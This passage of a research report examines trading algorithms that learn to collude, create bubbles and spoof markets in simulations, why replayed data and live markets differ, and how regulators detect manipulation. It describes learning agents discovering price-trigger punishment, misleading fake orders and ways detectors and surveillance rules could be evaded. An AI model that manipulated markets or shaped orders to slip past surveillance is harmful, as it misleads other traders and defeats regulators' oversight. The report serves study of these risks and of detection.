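The speculators can't see each other's orders, so any threat has to depend on the price. Under a price-trigger strategy, they trade cautiously until the price moves past a threshold, and then trade aggressively as a punishment. In the example, breaking away raises the price by 75 cents instead of 60. The extra 15 cents is easy to notice if noise traders usually move the price by five cents, but not if they move it by 50. Goldstein reports that the learning speculators developed such strategies when there was little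 noise. They gave up immediate profit because they had learned that breaking away would push the price past the threshold and provoke aggressive trading.

When there was a lot of noise, the speculators held back for another reason, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". If noise traders raise the price by another 50 cents, the speculator who bought 4,500 shares loses $225, whereas each would still have made $300 if both had bought 3,000. If noise traders lower the price by 50 cents instead, the larger purchase does better. It also earns more on average, but its results vary more, so a learner is more likely to have an unlucky run with it and underestimate its value. The learner then stops choosing it and never finds out that its estimate was too low. After a lucky run, it would have kept buying 4,500 shares and soon discovered that its estimate was too high. Underestimates of the larger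 purchase therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, which makes the speculators more cautious.

Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. If every speculator makes the same mistake, they all trade less and earn more. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the traders "basically converge to this pattern where they are not acting aggressively".

The researchers compared the speculators' profits with two benchmarks, the profit from competing and the profit of a perfect cartel, which would be $1,600 and $1,800 in the two-trader example. Profits in the simulations were above the competitive level when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. Presumably, a moderate amount of noise is enough to conceal a deviation but not enough to distort what the speculators learn. Collusion can also raise profits more when there are more speculators. Under the same simple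 assumptions, a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than the speculators would by competing, and a cartel of five earns 80% more.

Whether over-pruning counts as collusion is debatable, because no threat deters the speculators, and one that tried the larger trade again would face no retaliation. Goldstein groups it with collusion sustained by threats because both reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. Regulators therefore have good reason to care about over-pruning, though the remedies could differ. A better learning method would remove the errors that cause over-pruning, but it might make traders better at sustaining threats.

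### Bubbles that several traders plan together

The speculators in the collusion study used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, in which a program adjusts to past outcomes. Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) describes further work from the same project, in which the speculators also have a planning module that lets them anticipate how a trade today will change the conditions they face later. Knowledge at Wharton presented this research to a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

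The new market adds positive-feedback investors (trend followers). It also has arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capacity to correct it. In Goldstein's illustration, the asset's true value rises and the speculators buy so aggressively that they push the price above it. The positive-feedback investors follow the trend, and the speculators sell out as the price returns to the true value. A negative bubble follows the reverse pattern.

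Speculators find it much harder to coordinate on creating a large bubble than on holding back. Once the bubble has formed, each of them wants to sell before the others, so a plan that suited them all at the start is no longer in anyone's interest. Dou calls this time inconsistency. The speculators also have no easy way to punish a deviation if a large bubble never appears.

In the simulations, the speculators overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which are similar to the threats in the collusion study but more complicated. When feedback trading was strong, the speculators converged without communicating on strategies that created and exploited bubbles. Speculators that used reactive Q-learning behaved differently in the same comparison.

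The speculators combine collusion with manipulation. They hold back from selling too early, and they profit because the price misleads the investors who follow it. The two market makers in the spoofing model show a weaker form of this combination. One may benefit from the other's false signals, but nothing suggests that either holds back for fear of punishment.

Manipulation doesn't require planning, since Mizuta's program learned a pump-and-dump on its own without it. Planning seems to matter for the joint version, in which the speculators have to time their sales around one another. The researchers supplied the planning module and the investors who chase prices, but the speculators found the bubble strategy themselves.

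What an agent learns depends on what its reward measures. Some researchers write manipulation into the reward, as Zheng did in a study from October 2026. An agent that receives a bonus for distorting a price will probably learn to distort it. Such an experiment can test how well a manipulative strategy works or generate examples for training a detector, but it can't show that an agent rewarded only for profit would discover the strategy.

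### Training time, similar algorithms and new competitors

One objection to all these results is that learning in a live market would take too long and cost too much. In the online experiment by Cartea and colleagues, the market makers at first chose all their actions at random. The random share fell gradually to half after about 69,000 steps and to 1% after about 460,000. With six and a half hours of trading a day, 460,000 steps would take ten trading days at half-second intervals and nearly five months at five-second intervals, and few firms would let a program trade at random for that long.

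Cartea and colleagues reply that firms would realistically do most or all of the training offline. This reply is strong for spoofing, because their market makers trained offline manipulated more often together than alone. It is less convincing for price-trigger collusion, because a speculator has to learn how its competitors will punish it. A firm could put learning competitors into its own simulator, but real competitors might use different thresholds or not punish deviations at all.

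Real firms also use different algorithms, whereas experiments often give every trader the same one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji partly concede this objection in an interview, Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, where they list similar algorithms, concentrated AI technology and a monopoly of data among the conditions that increase the capacity for collusion. More varied algorithms should therefore reduce that capacity.

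However, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, prove that Q-learning traders with different starting policies and settings can converge on the same strategy if they all learn from the same market prices. The proof assumes that the traders explore enough, that their collective behaviour has only a weak effect on the rewards they learn from, and that each AI trader is too small to influence the price. The strategy they converge on is the best one for a trader who takes prices as given, so this is herding, not collusion. The result weakens the assumption that different software guarantees different behaviour, but it doesn't show that a varied group of large traders would learn to hold back.

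New competitors are a more serious problem for colluding traders. Suppose a third speculator with the same information enters the earlier example while the other two are each buying 3,000 shares. Its best response is also to buy 3,000. The price then rises by 90 cents, and each of the three makes $900, the same as if all three competed, so a single newcomer eliminates the benefit of holding back.

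The three could learn to cut their purchases to 2,000 shares each and make $1,200, but the temptation to break away grows with the number of traders. The minimum value of ρ rises from 0.53 with two speculators to 0.57 with three and 0.64 with five. None of these is impossibly high for traders who meet every few seconds. A bigger obstacle is that the newcomer must also learn the arrangement, and its exploration will disrupt the others' learning.

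Dou, Goldstein and Ji's findings about data monopolies suggest that competitors can't easily enter if they lack the private information. Entry is much more effective where traders have no private information to protect. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, the profit per AI trader falls towards zero as more traders use the same learned strategy. Collusion like that in these simulations is therefore most plausible among a few firms with exclusive data. Over-pruning is more fragile, because a newcomer that has learned to value larger trades correctly can make them without provoking punishment.

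## Whether the simulated results carry over to real markets

Fake orders worked in the simulations because researchers had programmed the other traders to treat the order book as reliable. People have also made money from fake orders on real exchanges, so the finding that they can be profitable doesn't depend on the simulators. It is much less certain that a firm's training methods would let an algorithm discover the strategy, or that the firm would then leave the algorithm free to use it.

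### People who profited from fake orders

Public market data usually omit traders' names, so an outsider can't tell whether the person who cancelled a large bid is the one who just sold. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, avoided this problem by using Korea Exchange data that identified individual accounts. They found investors who placed orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look heavily tilted to one side, then profited from the market's reaction. The strategy relied on what the exchange disclosed about its order book at the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other exchanges.

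In one of two criminal cases involving trading programs, a jury convicted the US futures trader Michael Coscia in 2015. He had made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks of 2011 with software he had commissioned. The software posted a small order at the price he wanted and much larger orders on the other side, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second, or sooner if one began to trade. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

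Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures using a program that kept several large sell orders a few ticks above the best ask. It moved them whenever the price moved, so they were almost never filled. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to forfeit about $12.8 million.

Coscia and Sarao each intended to spoof and had software built to do it. Their profits are evidence that real traders, including fast professional ones, react to fake orders, but not that a program would discover the strategy on its own. Their cases are also weak evidence of how often spoofing is profitable, because a spoofer who loses money soon stops and rarely ends up in court.

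The ordinary response to imbalance looks modest by comparison. Nandi and colleagues measured it for five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. When Microsoft's book went from balanced to containing only buy orders, the price rose by an average of 0.48 half-spreads over the next second. For Intel the figure was 0.35, and for Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were then several ticks wide, it was at most 0.03. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs two half-spreads, so a spoofer who used market orders for both trades would have lost money within that second, even in Microsoft. Spoofing for small price moves therefore suits traders who use limit orders for the genuine trade, as Coscia and the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model did.

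The low figures for Apple and Amazon may be out of date. Amazon's average spread in the April 2023 data was 1.2 cents, close to the one-cent tick, which makes it more like Microsoft in 2012.

These measurements can also be used to check ABIDES, the simulator that Byrd used. When Nandi and colleagues placed a small display of orders in it, the price moved 0.09 half-spreads in a second. For the same change in imbalance, the predicted move was 0.07 based on the Microsoft data and 0.05 based on the Intel data. For the largest display, the simulated price again moved 0.09, while the predictions were 0.24 and 0.17. At least with that mix of traders, which differed from Byrd's, the simulator didn't exaggerate how strongly prices follow the order book.

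### Why replayed data cannot teach an agent to mislead

Suppose a developer records every order from one trading day and plays the recording back while an agent trades. The agent holds 100 shares and offers them at $10.01. In the recording, somebody sends a market order to buy at four seconds past ten.

1. The agent posts nothing else. The buyer arrives at four seconds past ten, and the agent sells.
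2. The developer rewinds the recording. This time the agent also posts a bid for 700 shares at ten o'clock. The buyer arrives at exactly the same moment, because that person made the decision on a day when the 700-share bid did not exist.
3. The agent tries the same bid at a time when the recording contains no buyer. No buyer appears.
4. The bid has therefore never helped a sale. It has sometimes cost money, because recorded sellers can trade with it just before the price falls. Training lowers the agent's estimate of its value.

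The benefit of a false signal is

[P(sale, with fake bid) − P(sale, without it)] × profit per sale

In the Amazon example, where the two probabilities were 0.567 and 0.472, the benefit was about 0.06 cents a share. In a replay, the two probabilities are equal, so the benefit is zero no matter how many days the agent trains on.

The same reasoning applies to a pump-and-dump, since recorded trend followers can't chase a price rise that didn't happen on the day. But an agent can learn benchmark manipulation in a replay because it doesn't need other traders to react. If the developer recalculates the closing average to include the agent's own trades, an overpriced purchase raises that average, and an agent that receives the payout from an outside contract tied to it can learn to make such purchases.

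An agent trained on a replay can also learn to spoof even though spoofing achieves nothing there. Suppose the agent's description of the market includes volume imbalance, and the developer counts the agent's own orders in it. In the recording, buyers arrive more often when the book is buy-heavy, so Q-learning gives a high value to holding shares in a buy-heavy book. When the agent posts its 700-share bid, the book counts as buy-heavy, and the update rule credits the bid with that high value. If the agent's own bids created half of the buy-heavy books it saw, the table would put the chance of a sale at about 0.52, although those bids actually left it at 0.47. The agent would then spoof in the replay, and might keep doing so in a live market where spoofing works. The developer can remove the error by leaving the agent's own orders out of the imbalance, or by using a training method that credits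 each order only with the money that followed it.

Firms have other sources of training data, and the risk differs among them.

| Training method | Do other traders react to the agent's orders? | What the agent can learn about fake orders |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed market data | No | Nothing true, though it may overvalue them by mistake |
| The firm's records of its own past orders | They reacted to the orders the firm really placed | Whatever effect those orders seemed to have |
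| A simulator fitted to market data | As the simulator's model dictates | That they work, if the model links trading to displayed orders |
| Live trading | Yes | Their real effect, at real cost |

A firm's own records can mislead an algorithm trained on them. If the firm's human traders tended to post large bids when they expected a price rise, the records will contain many large bids followed by rises. Without data on the traders' reasons, the algorithm may treat the bids as the cause of the rises.

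An agent is probably most likely to learn to spoof in a simulator fitted to real data. A developer who estimates fill probabilities from that data and makes them depend on the displayed book has built much the same market as the one in the theorem, perhaps without thinking about manipulation. The artificial order book in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* reacted to the agent's orders, and the agent learned to profit by tilting the book.

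A replay also hides manipulation from the people testing an agent. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) is a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee on how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, Hall wanted firms to train and test trading algorithms extensively in sandboxes with many interacting agents. Such sandboxes are useful for testing, because only a market that reacts can reveal an agent that exploits the reaction. But training in one also gives the agent its first chance to learn that misleading others is profitable. Nandi and colleagues ran the same orders through the same market path twice, once with prices that responded to displayed orders and once with prices that did not. The difference in final wealth is what the strategy gained from the response, although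 a strategy can gain from it and still lose money overall.

### Exploration, order limits and competitors

An agent trained safely on replayed data could still learn to manipulate if it kept learning from live trades. This could take months if the agent started from random actions.

Comparing just two sequences is much quicker. A trader would need about 430 trials of each to tell a 0.567 chance of a sale from a 0.472 chance, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At ten seconds a trial, that takes less than two and a half hours, plus the time spent waiting for a sell-heavy book. But an agent rewarded for profit has to detect the benefit among random price movements. A $100 share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves about three cents in five seconds, roughly 50 times the extra profit from the false signal. The agent would then need about 40,000 trials of each sequence,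 or about seven weeks of trading in one stock. A firm that trained a single policy on 100 similar stocks could collect that many trials in a few hours.

The money an algorithm could lose while learning to manipulate is therefore a bigger obstacle than the time it would need. An order must exceed 600 shares to tilt an average order book for Amazon stock. If a 600-share bid is filled and the price then drops by one cent, the trader loses $6, about as much as the false signal would add in total to 100 sales of 100 shares each. Few firms would let a program place such orders at random to see what happens.

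Many trading systems wouldn't let the algorithm place decoy orders, since the firms that use these systems commonly limit price, size and position. A limit on order size can prevent a single order from unbalancing the order book, if the limit is low relative to the number of shares already waiting in the book. Price and position limits are less effective because a decoy sits at an ordinary price and adds nothing to the position unless it trades.

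Competitors adapt too, but they still read the order book. Order book imbalance was still associated with large differences in trading in April 2023, more than a decade after Coscia's decoys, and the Dutch regulator found that year that it was a standard input to price predictions. Most large orders are presumably genuine, so a trader who ignored them all would lose more than one who was occasionally fooled. A small amount of spoofing can therefore still work, but not on a scale that would cause losses as large as those in Byrd's experiment.

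The direction of the simulated results carries over to real markets better than their size. A learning agent has an incentive to mislead other traders if it can post and cancel large orders and trains in a market that reacts to them. That incentive is small in heavily traded stocks. Most of the obstacles to learning manipulation are choices a firm makes and could change.

### No known case of self-taught manipulation

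No regulator appears to have publicly brought a case in which a trading algorithm learned to manipulate markets on its own. The OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the danger as a plausible future harm and states that no incident had occurred.

The absence of cases offers little reassurance, because regulators can't be expected to find them quickly. Coscia traded in 2011, settled with regulators in 2013 and faced a jury in 2015. Police arrested Sarao almost five years after his best-known trading day, the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On that timetable, manipulation by an agent that went live in 2025 might not become public until about 2030.

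An investigator would also have trouble recognising manipulation that an algorithm had taught itself. Exchange records contain orders and cancellations, which look the same whether a person designed the strategy or a program learned it. To tell the difference, the investigator would need the firm's code, training data and earlier versions of the policy. A firm that noticed odd behaviour could switch the agent off and call it a bug. Regulators with limited staff also have reason to choose cases like Coscia's, where a programmer can testify to what the client asked for. A settlement over a spoofing algorithm may never explain how the algorithm came to spoof, so a case already on record could involve learned spoofing that nobody identified.

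Suppose that self-taught manipulation, if it has happened, had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a public case by now. The lack of cases should then lower a 50% estimate that it has happened to about 47%. The lack of cases is stronger evidence against frequent, large-scale manipulation, which would have had many more chances to be exposed.

### Trading agents in late 2026

Retail investors gained access to AI trading agents faster than most professionals did. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began offering agents on 31 March, Robinhood let customers connect an AI agent to a share-trading account on 27 May, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

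On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 13 questions about these products and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked about brokers' responsibilities and when an agent or its developer would have to register. They also raised market integrity and the risk that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades. Robinhood's position is relevant to these questions because, as the broker, it can see an agent's orders but not how the agent arrived at them.

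Most of these agents are language models following a customer's instructions, and they don't adjust a policy after every trade as Q-learning does. But learning from profits can still happen across many accounts if customers drop the agents that lose money and copy the instructions of those that make it. This selects for profit, much as the genetic algorithm in Mizuta's pump-and-dump experiment did. Such selection would be slow and noisy. Most retail accounts are also too small to unbalance the order book of a large stock, though thinly traded cryptocurrencies are more vulnerable to this.

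Agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents run by the researchers' own company. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on popularity, for 21 days in February and March. In the second, around 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, from June to August. The agents did not trade very well. At some point in the first day, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. A simple mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39 percentage points per position.

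Barton and colleagues also gave leading models 416 recorded situations from this trading and found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Because the situations were replayed, the comparison could not have detected a model that made money by moving the market.

In November, professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said they expected to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have a stake in this forecast, which concerns agents that would replace a trader. An RL program that decides only how to split up and time a large order could be in use long before then.

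The Bank of England's public warnings have become broader as agents have spread. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee suggested that models might learn that market stress raises their profits and try to make it more likely (News Sniffer, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*). Six months later, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries to study how agents might affect trading (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

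Hall gave another speech, *Principals and Agents*, at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). These warnings are about what could happen, and none includes a reported case of an agent manipulating a market.

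### Language models as traders

The cleanest test would give a language model an account, the freedom to post and cancel orders, a market that reacts to those orders, and no instruction except to make money. Published tests come close to this but don't fully match it. Nandi and colleagues gave their two Claude models specific trading tasks rather than telling them only to make money. Making prices respond to displayed orders had no detectable effect on the models' market-making results, so there is no sign that they noticed they could move the price or tried to. They had little opportunity to discover this, because the sessions were short and ran without extended reasoning.

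The same researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the exact alert rules and asked it to search for profitable order schedules that would not trigger them. It refused in all 240 rounds, on the grounds that the request was for a spoofing schedule tuned to evade surveillance. But the prompt made the purpose obvious. A model told only to improve its profits would not have that cue, and could build a misleading sequence from orders that each looked reasonable. Byrd's social media experiment doesn't test this case, because its language model had no profit goal of its own.

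Language models may also be harder to fool than people in some markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put them in a laboratory market where human traders are known to form bubbles. The models were told the asset's true value, mostly priced it near that value, and formed only weak bubbles. A pump-and-dump would therefore probably earn less against them, so a simulator filled with language-model traders could make manipulation look less profitable than it would be among people.

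Real assets don't come with a stated value, and words can influence language models more easily than price movements can. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which models followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. None of the studies it reviews applies market-wide measures of herding to agents trading live, and almost all are limited to a simulated market or one firm's own systems.

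## Detecting manipulation when traders are anonymous

Public market feeds list orders, cancellations and trades without traders' names, so they can't show whether one trader was behind a whole sequence of them. Exchanges, regulators and trading firms know more, but each has incomplete information.

### Six messages with two explanations

Suppose a public feed shows these messages within two seconds:

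| Message | If one trader is spoofing | If everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New offer to sell 100 shares at $10.01 | The spoofer posts the genuine order | A saver sells some shares |
| 2. New bid for 400 shares at $10.00 | The spoofer posts a decoy | A market maker posts a quote |
| 3. New bid for 300 shares at $9.99 | The spoofer adds another decoy | A pension fund hopes to buy cheaply |
| 4. Somebody buys the 100 shares | A misled trader expects a price rise | An investor wants the shares |
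| 5. The bid for 400 disappears | The spoofer cancels | The market maker's price forecast falls |
| 6. The bid for 300 disappears | The spoofer cancels | The fund finds shares elsewhere |

The most detailed feeds give every order a number, so anyone can match a cancellation to the order it removes. But the owners of the three orders, the offer and the two bids, are still unknown. There are five ways to divide three orders among owners, and in three of them the seller also owned at least one of the bids. With ten orders there are 115,975 ways, and Apple's book received about seven new buy orders a second in the April 2023 data.

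Knowing who owned the orders would rule out some explanations, but it would not always show whether there was manipulation. One trader could own all three orders and still be an honest market maker that quoted on both sides and withdrew its bids when its forecast changed.

The orders contain some clues. Fabre and Challet noticed that the cryptocurrency orders their model flagged often came in bursts of similar, round sizes, and inferred that a single trader had probably sent each burst. That is reasonable, but a program that legitimately splits up a large purchase could produce the same pattern.

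| Observer | What the observer can connect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a detailed public feed | A cancellation and the order it removes | Who owned the order |
| An exchange | Orders from the same member on that exchange | The member's orders elsewhere |
| A regulator with a cross-market audit trail | One customer's orders across brokers and exchanges | The customer's reasons, and markets outside the trail |
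| The trading firm | Its own orders, code and training records | Whose orders reacted to its own |

An exchange's members include brokers, who trade for many customers. If the exchange knows only which broker sent each order, one customer's sale and another's cancelled bids can look like a spoof. Conversely, if a spoofer uses two brokers, each broker's orders look innocent.

Unlike outsiders, a firm's compliance staff can inspect what the agent has learned and run it in a simulator. But they can't see who bought because of the firm's bid, so they may struggle to show that the bid misled anyone.

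### How Byrd's detector worked

Byrd got around anonymity by using a simulator, which recorded the sender of every order. He split each trader's orders and cancellations for a market day into separate sequences of twenty actions. This produced 2,611,707 sequences, of which 84,666, or 3.2%, came from the hand-written spoofer. He used 64% to train neural networks, 16% to check their progress and 20% for the final test. Because spoofing was rare, he repeated the spoofing examples in training to give them more weight.

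Byrd recorded four facts about each action and tested how useful they were for detecting spoofing, using a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards. The test set contained about 505,400 honest sequences and 16,900 spoofing sequences.

| What the network knew about each action | False alarms | Spoofing sequences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to the best quote | 294,816 | 7,055 |
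| Quantity | 0 | 15,537 |
| Whether it was on the buy or sell side | 3,411 | 18 |
| Whether it placed or cancelled an order | 556 | 18 |
| Both side and place-or-cancel | 88 | 4 |

Adding more facts to the last pair didn't improve the results. Byrd then used that pair to compare six kinds of network. The convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in a sequence, raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence. Another design did slightly better, with 32 false alarms and no misses, while the simplest raised 125 false alarms and missed six sequences. Byrd chose the convolutional network as his detector, and later used its score during training to discourage an agent from spoofing.

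The networks had an easier task than detecting spoofing in a real market. Every sequence from the spoofing program counted as spoofing, whether or not it misled anyone, unless Byrd had switched the program to its honest mode. The networks therefore had to recognise one program's habits. The timing of a trader's orders and cancellations alone was enough to catch all but 18 of the spoofing sequences. Timing would be much less useful in a real market, where honest traders cancel nearly all their orders. Byrd's traders also included no dedicated market maker, the kind of honest trader most likely to resemble a spoofer.

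The training and test sequences came from the same shuffled collection, so the test didn't include an unfamiliar spoofer. The detector responded strongly to the learning agent, which was new to it, but nobody had separately labelled that agent's sequences as honest or deceptive, so the detector's error rate on them is unknown.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even if the detector worked just as well in a real market, the value of an alarm would depend on how common spoofing was:

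share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the proportion of sequences that are spoofing, s is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of honest sequences that it flags. In Byrd's test s was almost exactly 1, and f was 36 / 505,400, or about 7.1 in 100,000.

If one sequence in 100,000 is spoofing, ten million sequences contain 100 spoofs, and the detector catches nearly all of them. It also raises about 712 false alarms among the other 9,999,900 sequences, so only about 100 of its 812 alarms, or one in eight, are correct.

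| How common spoofing is | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 31 (Byrd's data) | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to a real market. The false-alarm rate could easily be ten times higher among real market makers, which would have the same effect as making spoofing ten times rarer.

A detector with one correct alarm in eight still does far better than picking sequences at random, but the number of alarms is a problem. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a US database of orders in shares and options, took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). If only 1% of those events formed sequences like Byrd's, the detector would examine about 300 million sequences and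 raise some 22,000 false alarms a day.

Identity data can make false alarms manageable because it lets investigators count alarms per trader, which is impossible on an anonymous feed. At Byrd's false-alarm rate, an honest trader who sends 1,000 sequences a day sets off one alarm every two weeks. A trader who sends as many but spoofs in a tenth of them sets off 100 a day. Investigators could ignore isolated alarms and look for traders with dozens. This works only if false alarms fall fairly evenly on honest traders, because an honest program whose trading resembled spoofing would set off the detector day after day.

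Accuracy is also a misleading measure when spoofing is rare. In a student project at Stevens Institute of Technology, Koduru trained a Q-learning detector in a simulated market. It was right about 99% of the time but had an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of spoofing caught, so a score of zero means the detector caught none. It had learned to answer "no spoofing" because that was nearly always correct.

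Koduru also gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, descriptions of single moments in the market. GPT-4 never reported spoofing. This result is weak evidence about what language models can detect today, because a single moment doesn't contain the sequence of orders that makes up a spoof, and much stronger models now exist.

### Tests on real trading data

Researchers rarely get real data that identify traders. Lee and colleagues found spoofing in their Korean records by applying fixed rules to the size of an account's orders and the sequence of its actions.

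Byrd summarises a similar study from Brazil, Mendonça and De Genaro (2020), which used private data from a brokerage. The data identified each trader by an anonymous code that stayed the same from order to order. Experts designed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, that could pick out likely spoofing. A detector therefore doesn't need traders' names, as long as their codes are consistent. But a brokerage has only its own customers' orders, and identifying likely spoofing doesn't confirm it.

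In China, Li, Wu and Liu (2017) used data obtained from regulators after publicised enforcement actions. Byrd reports that several standard classification methods could detect the days on which spoofing had occurred. This helps an investigator decide which days to examine, but it doesn't identify the trader responsible.

Other studies show that detection depends heavily on the type of data. Leangarun and colleagues (2016) gave a neural network only completed trades. According to Byrd, it could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing, as one would expect, since a spoofer's decoy orders seldom trade. Cao and colleagues (2014) had success detecting artificial spoofing sequences inserted into historical data for four stocks. However, the historical traders could not react to the inserted orders, so the test covered only the spoofer's side of a real spoof.

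The 2025 method from Fabre and Challet needs neither traders' identities nor labelled examples. For each new order, a neural network predicts how the price will move over the next second, with and without that order. The program then calculates whether the order would reduce the expected costs of a hypothetical spoofer who wants to sell $100 worth of the asset, after accounting for fees and the risk of an unwanted trade. If so, it flags the order. The calculation takes less than 100 microseconds, fast enough for an exchange to use during trading.

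The study applied its rule to 88.3 million Coinbase orders, of which 8.6 million were for at least $4,500. The rule flagged 31% of these large orders, or about 2.7 million in four days, nearly eight a second. It doesn't check whether anyone cancelled the order or traded on the other side, so it identifies orders that a spoofer could have used, probably including many honest ones.

Flagged large orders averaged $25,291 and sat 7.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from the best price, compared with $15,980 and 4.06 basis points for other large orders. Fabre and Challet regard these differences, and the larger price movements that followed flagged orders, as validation of the method. But the rule favours orders that are big enough to move the price and far enough away to avoid trading, so it would probably select large, distant orders even in a market with no spoofers. The price movements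 suggest that the network can predict prices, but they aren't evidence of what the traders intended. The paper also dates the training data to December 2022 and the flagged orders to December 2024, so either the model was two years old or one of the dates is wrong.

*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) applies contrastive learning to the order book, which trains a network to give similar examples similar numerical descriptions and to separate examples that differ. Looking at several price levels together could help detect layering, which a measure based only on the best prices can miss, but it can't recover the traders' identities, which are missing from the data.

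### No clean baseline and few reliable labels

Wang and Wellman could simulate the same market with and without a spoofer. A real trading day happens only once, and nobody can be sure it was free of spoofing. A detector that learns normal trading from data containing undiscovered spoofing may treat that spoofing as normal.

Hidden spoofing also distorts the test results. Suppose researchers believe that 10,000 sequences are honest, but 20 of them are spoofs. A perfect detector would flag all 20, and the researchers would record them as false alarms, a rate of 0.2%, about 28 times the rate in Byrd's test. Fabre and Challet's data may have a related problem. They expect spoofing to be much more common on cryptocurrency exchanges than on regulated stock markets, so the price responses their network learned as normal may already include responses to manipulation.

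Labels from court cases are more trustworthy, and Fabre and Challet note that attempts to predict manipulation often rely on them. But there are few cases. Byrd reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. One case can supply thousands of orders, but if they all come from the same few people, a detector may learn those people's habits.

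Prosecutors also tend to bring the cases they can prove. Suppose they have caught 10 of 100 spoofers, all 10 used similar methods, and the other 90 used different ones. A detector trained on these cases finds 90% of the spoofers who use the similar methods and 20% of the rest. Tests on known cases would suggest that it catches 90% of spoofers, but it catches only 27 of the 100 in the whole market.

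This matters especially for learning agents, because the known cases all involve people. Sarao kept his sell orders a few ticks from the best price so that they wouldn't trade. The market maker in the Amazon example posts its large bid at the best price and benefits if the bid is filled. Fabre and Challet's rule assumes that a spoofer pays to get rid of anything it buys by accident, and the rule flagged no large orders at the best price. Fabre and Challet think this result challenges models like the one from Cartea and colleagues. The result may instead reflect two kinds of manipulator, one that tries to avoid fills and one that accepts them. A manipulator that keeps learning may also adapt to the detector.

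### Manipulation across exchanges, assets and traders

If the offer to sell in the six messages were on one exchange and the two bids were on another, the first exchange would see an ordinary sale and the second would see two cancelled bids. Neither would have reason to investigate, but buyers who watch prices on both exchanges could still react to the bids.

The fake order and the genuine trade can also involve different assets. Fabre and Challet found that large bitcoin orders affected the predicted price of ether, another cryptocurrency, more clearly than ether orders affected bitcoin's. They calculated the costs and profits of spoofing one asset to trade the other, but did not try to detect it because they considered detection too hard without trader identities. Benchmark manipulation can be even harder to recognise because the profit comes from a separate contract, so someone who sees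 only the trades sees an investor paying too much.

Even complete identity data may not be enough to detect manipulation when several agents learn together. In the Cisco simulations by Cartea and colleagues, the cautious market maker appeared to benefit from false signals that the tolerant one created. A search for traders who posted a decoy and then profited from it could overlook the cautious market maker. Checking groups of traders takes far more work, because 1,000 traders can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

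### What US regulators can see

Since the late 1980s, brokers have answered US regulators' requests for information with electronic "blue sheets". These list completed trades and the customers behind them, but not orders or cancellations, so a decoy order that never traded doesn't appear. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which they reported was fully in place in July 2024. The SEC describes the CAT as the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets, and says it is used to investigate layering and spoofing.

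The CAT follows each order from the broker to its execution or cancellation, and links it to a customer code. The broker converts the customer's tax number into an intermediate code, and a separate, secure system converts that into the final one. The same person should therefore have the same code at every broker. If one trader had sent five of the six messages through two brokers and two exchanges, a regulator could discover this without knowing the trader's name. The system is weaker for foreign customers, who can end up with several codes if they show different identity documents to different brokers.

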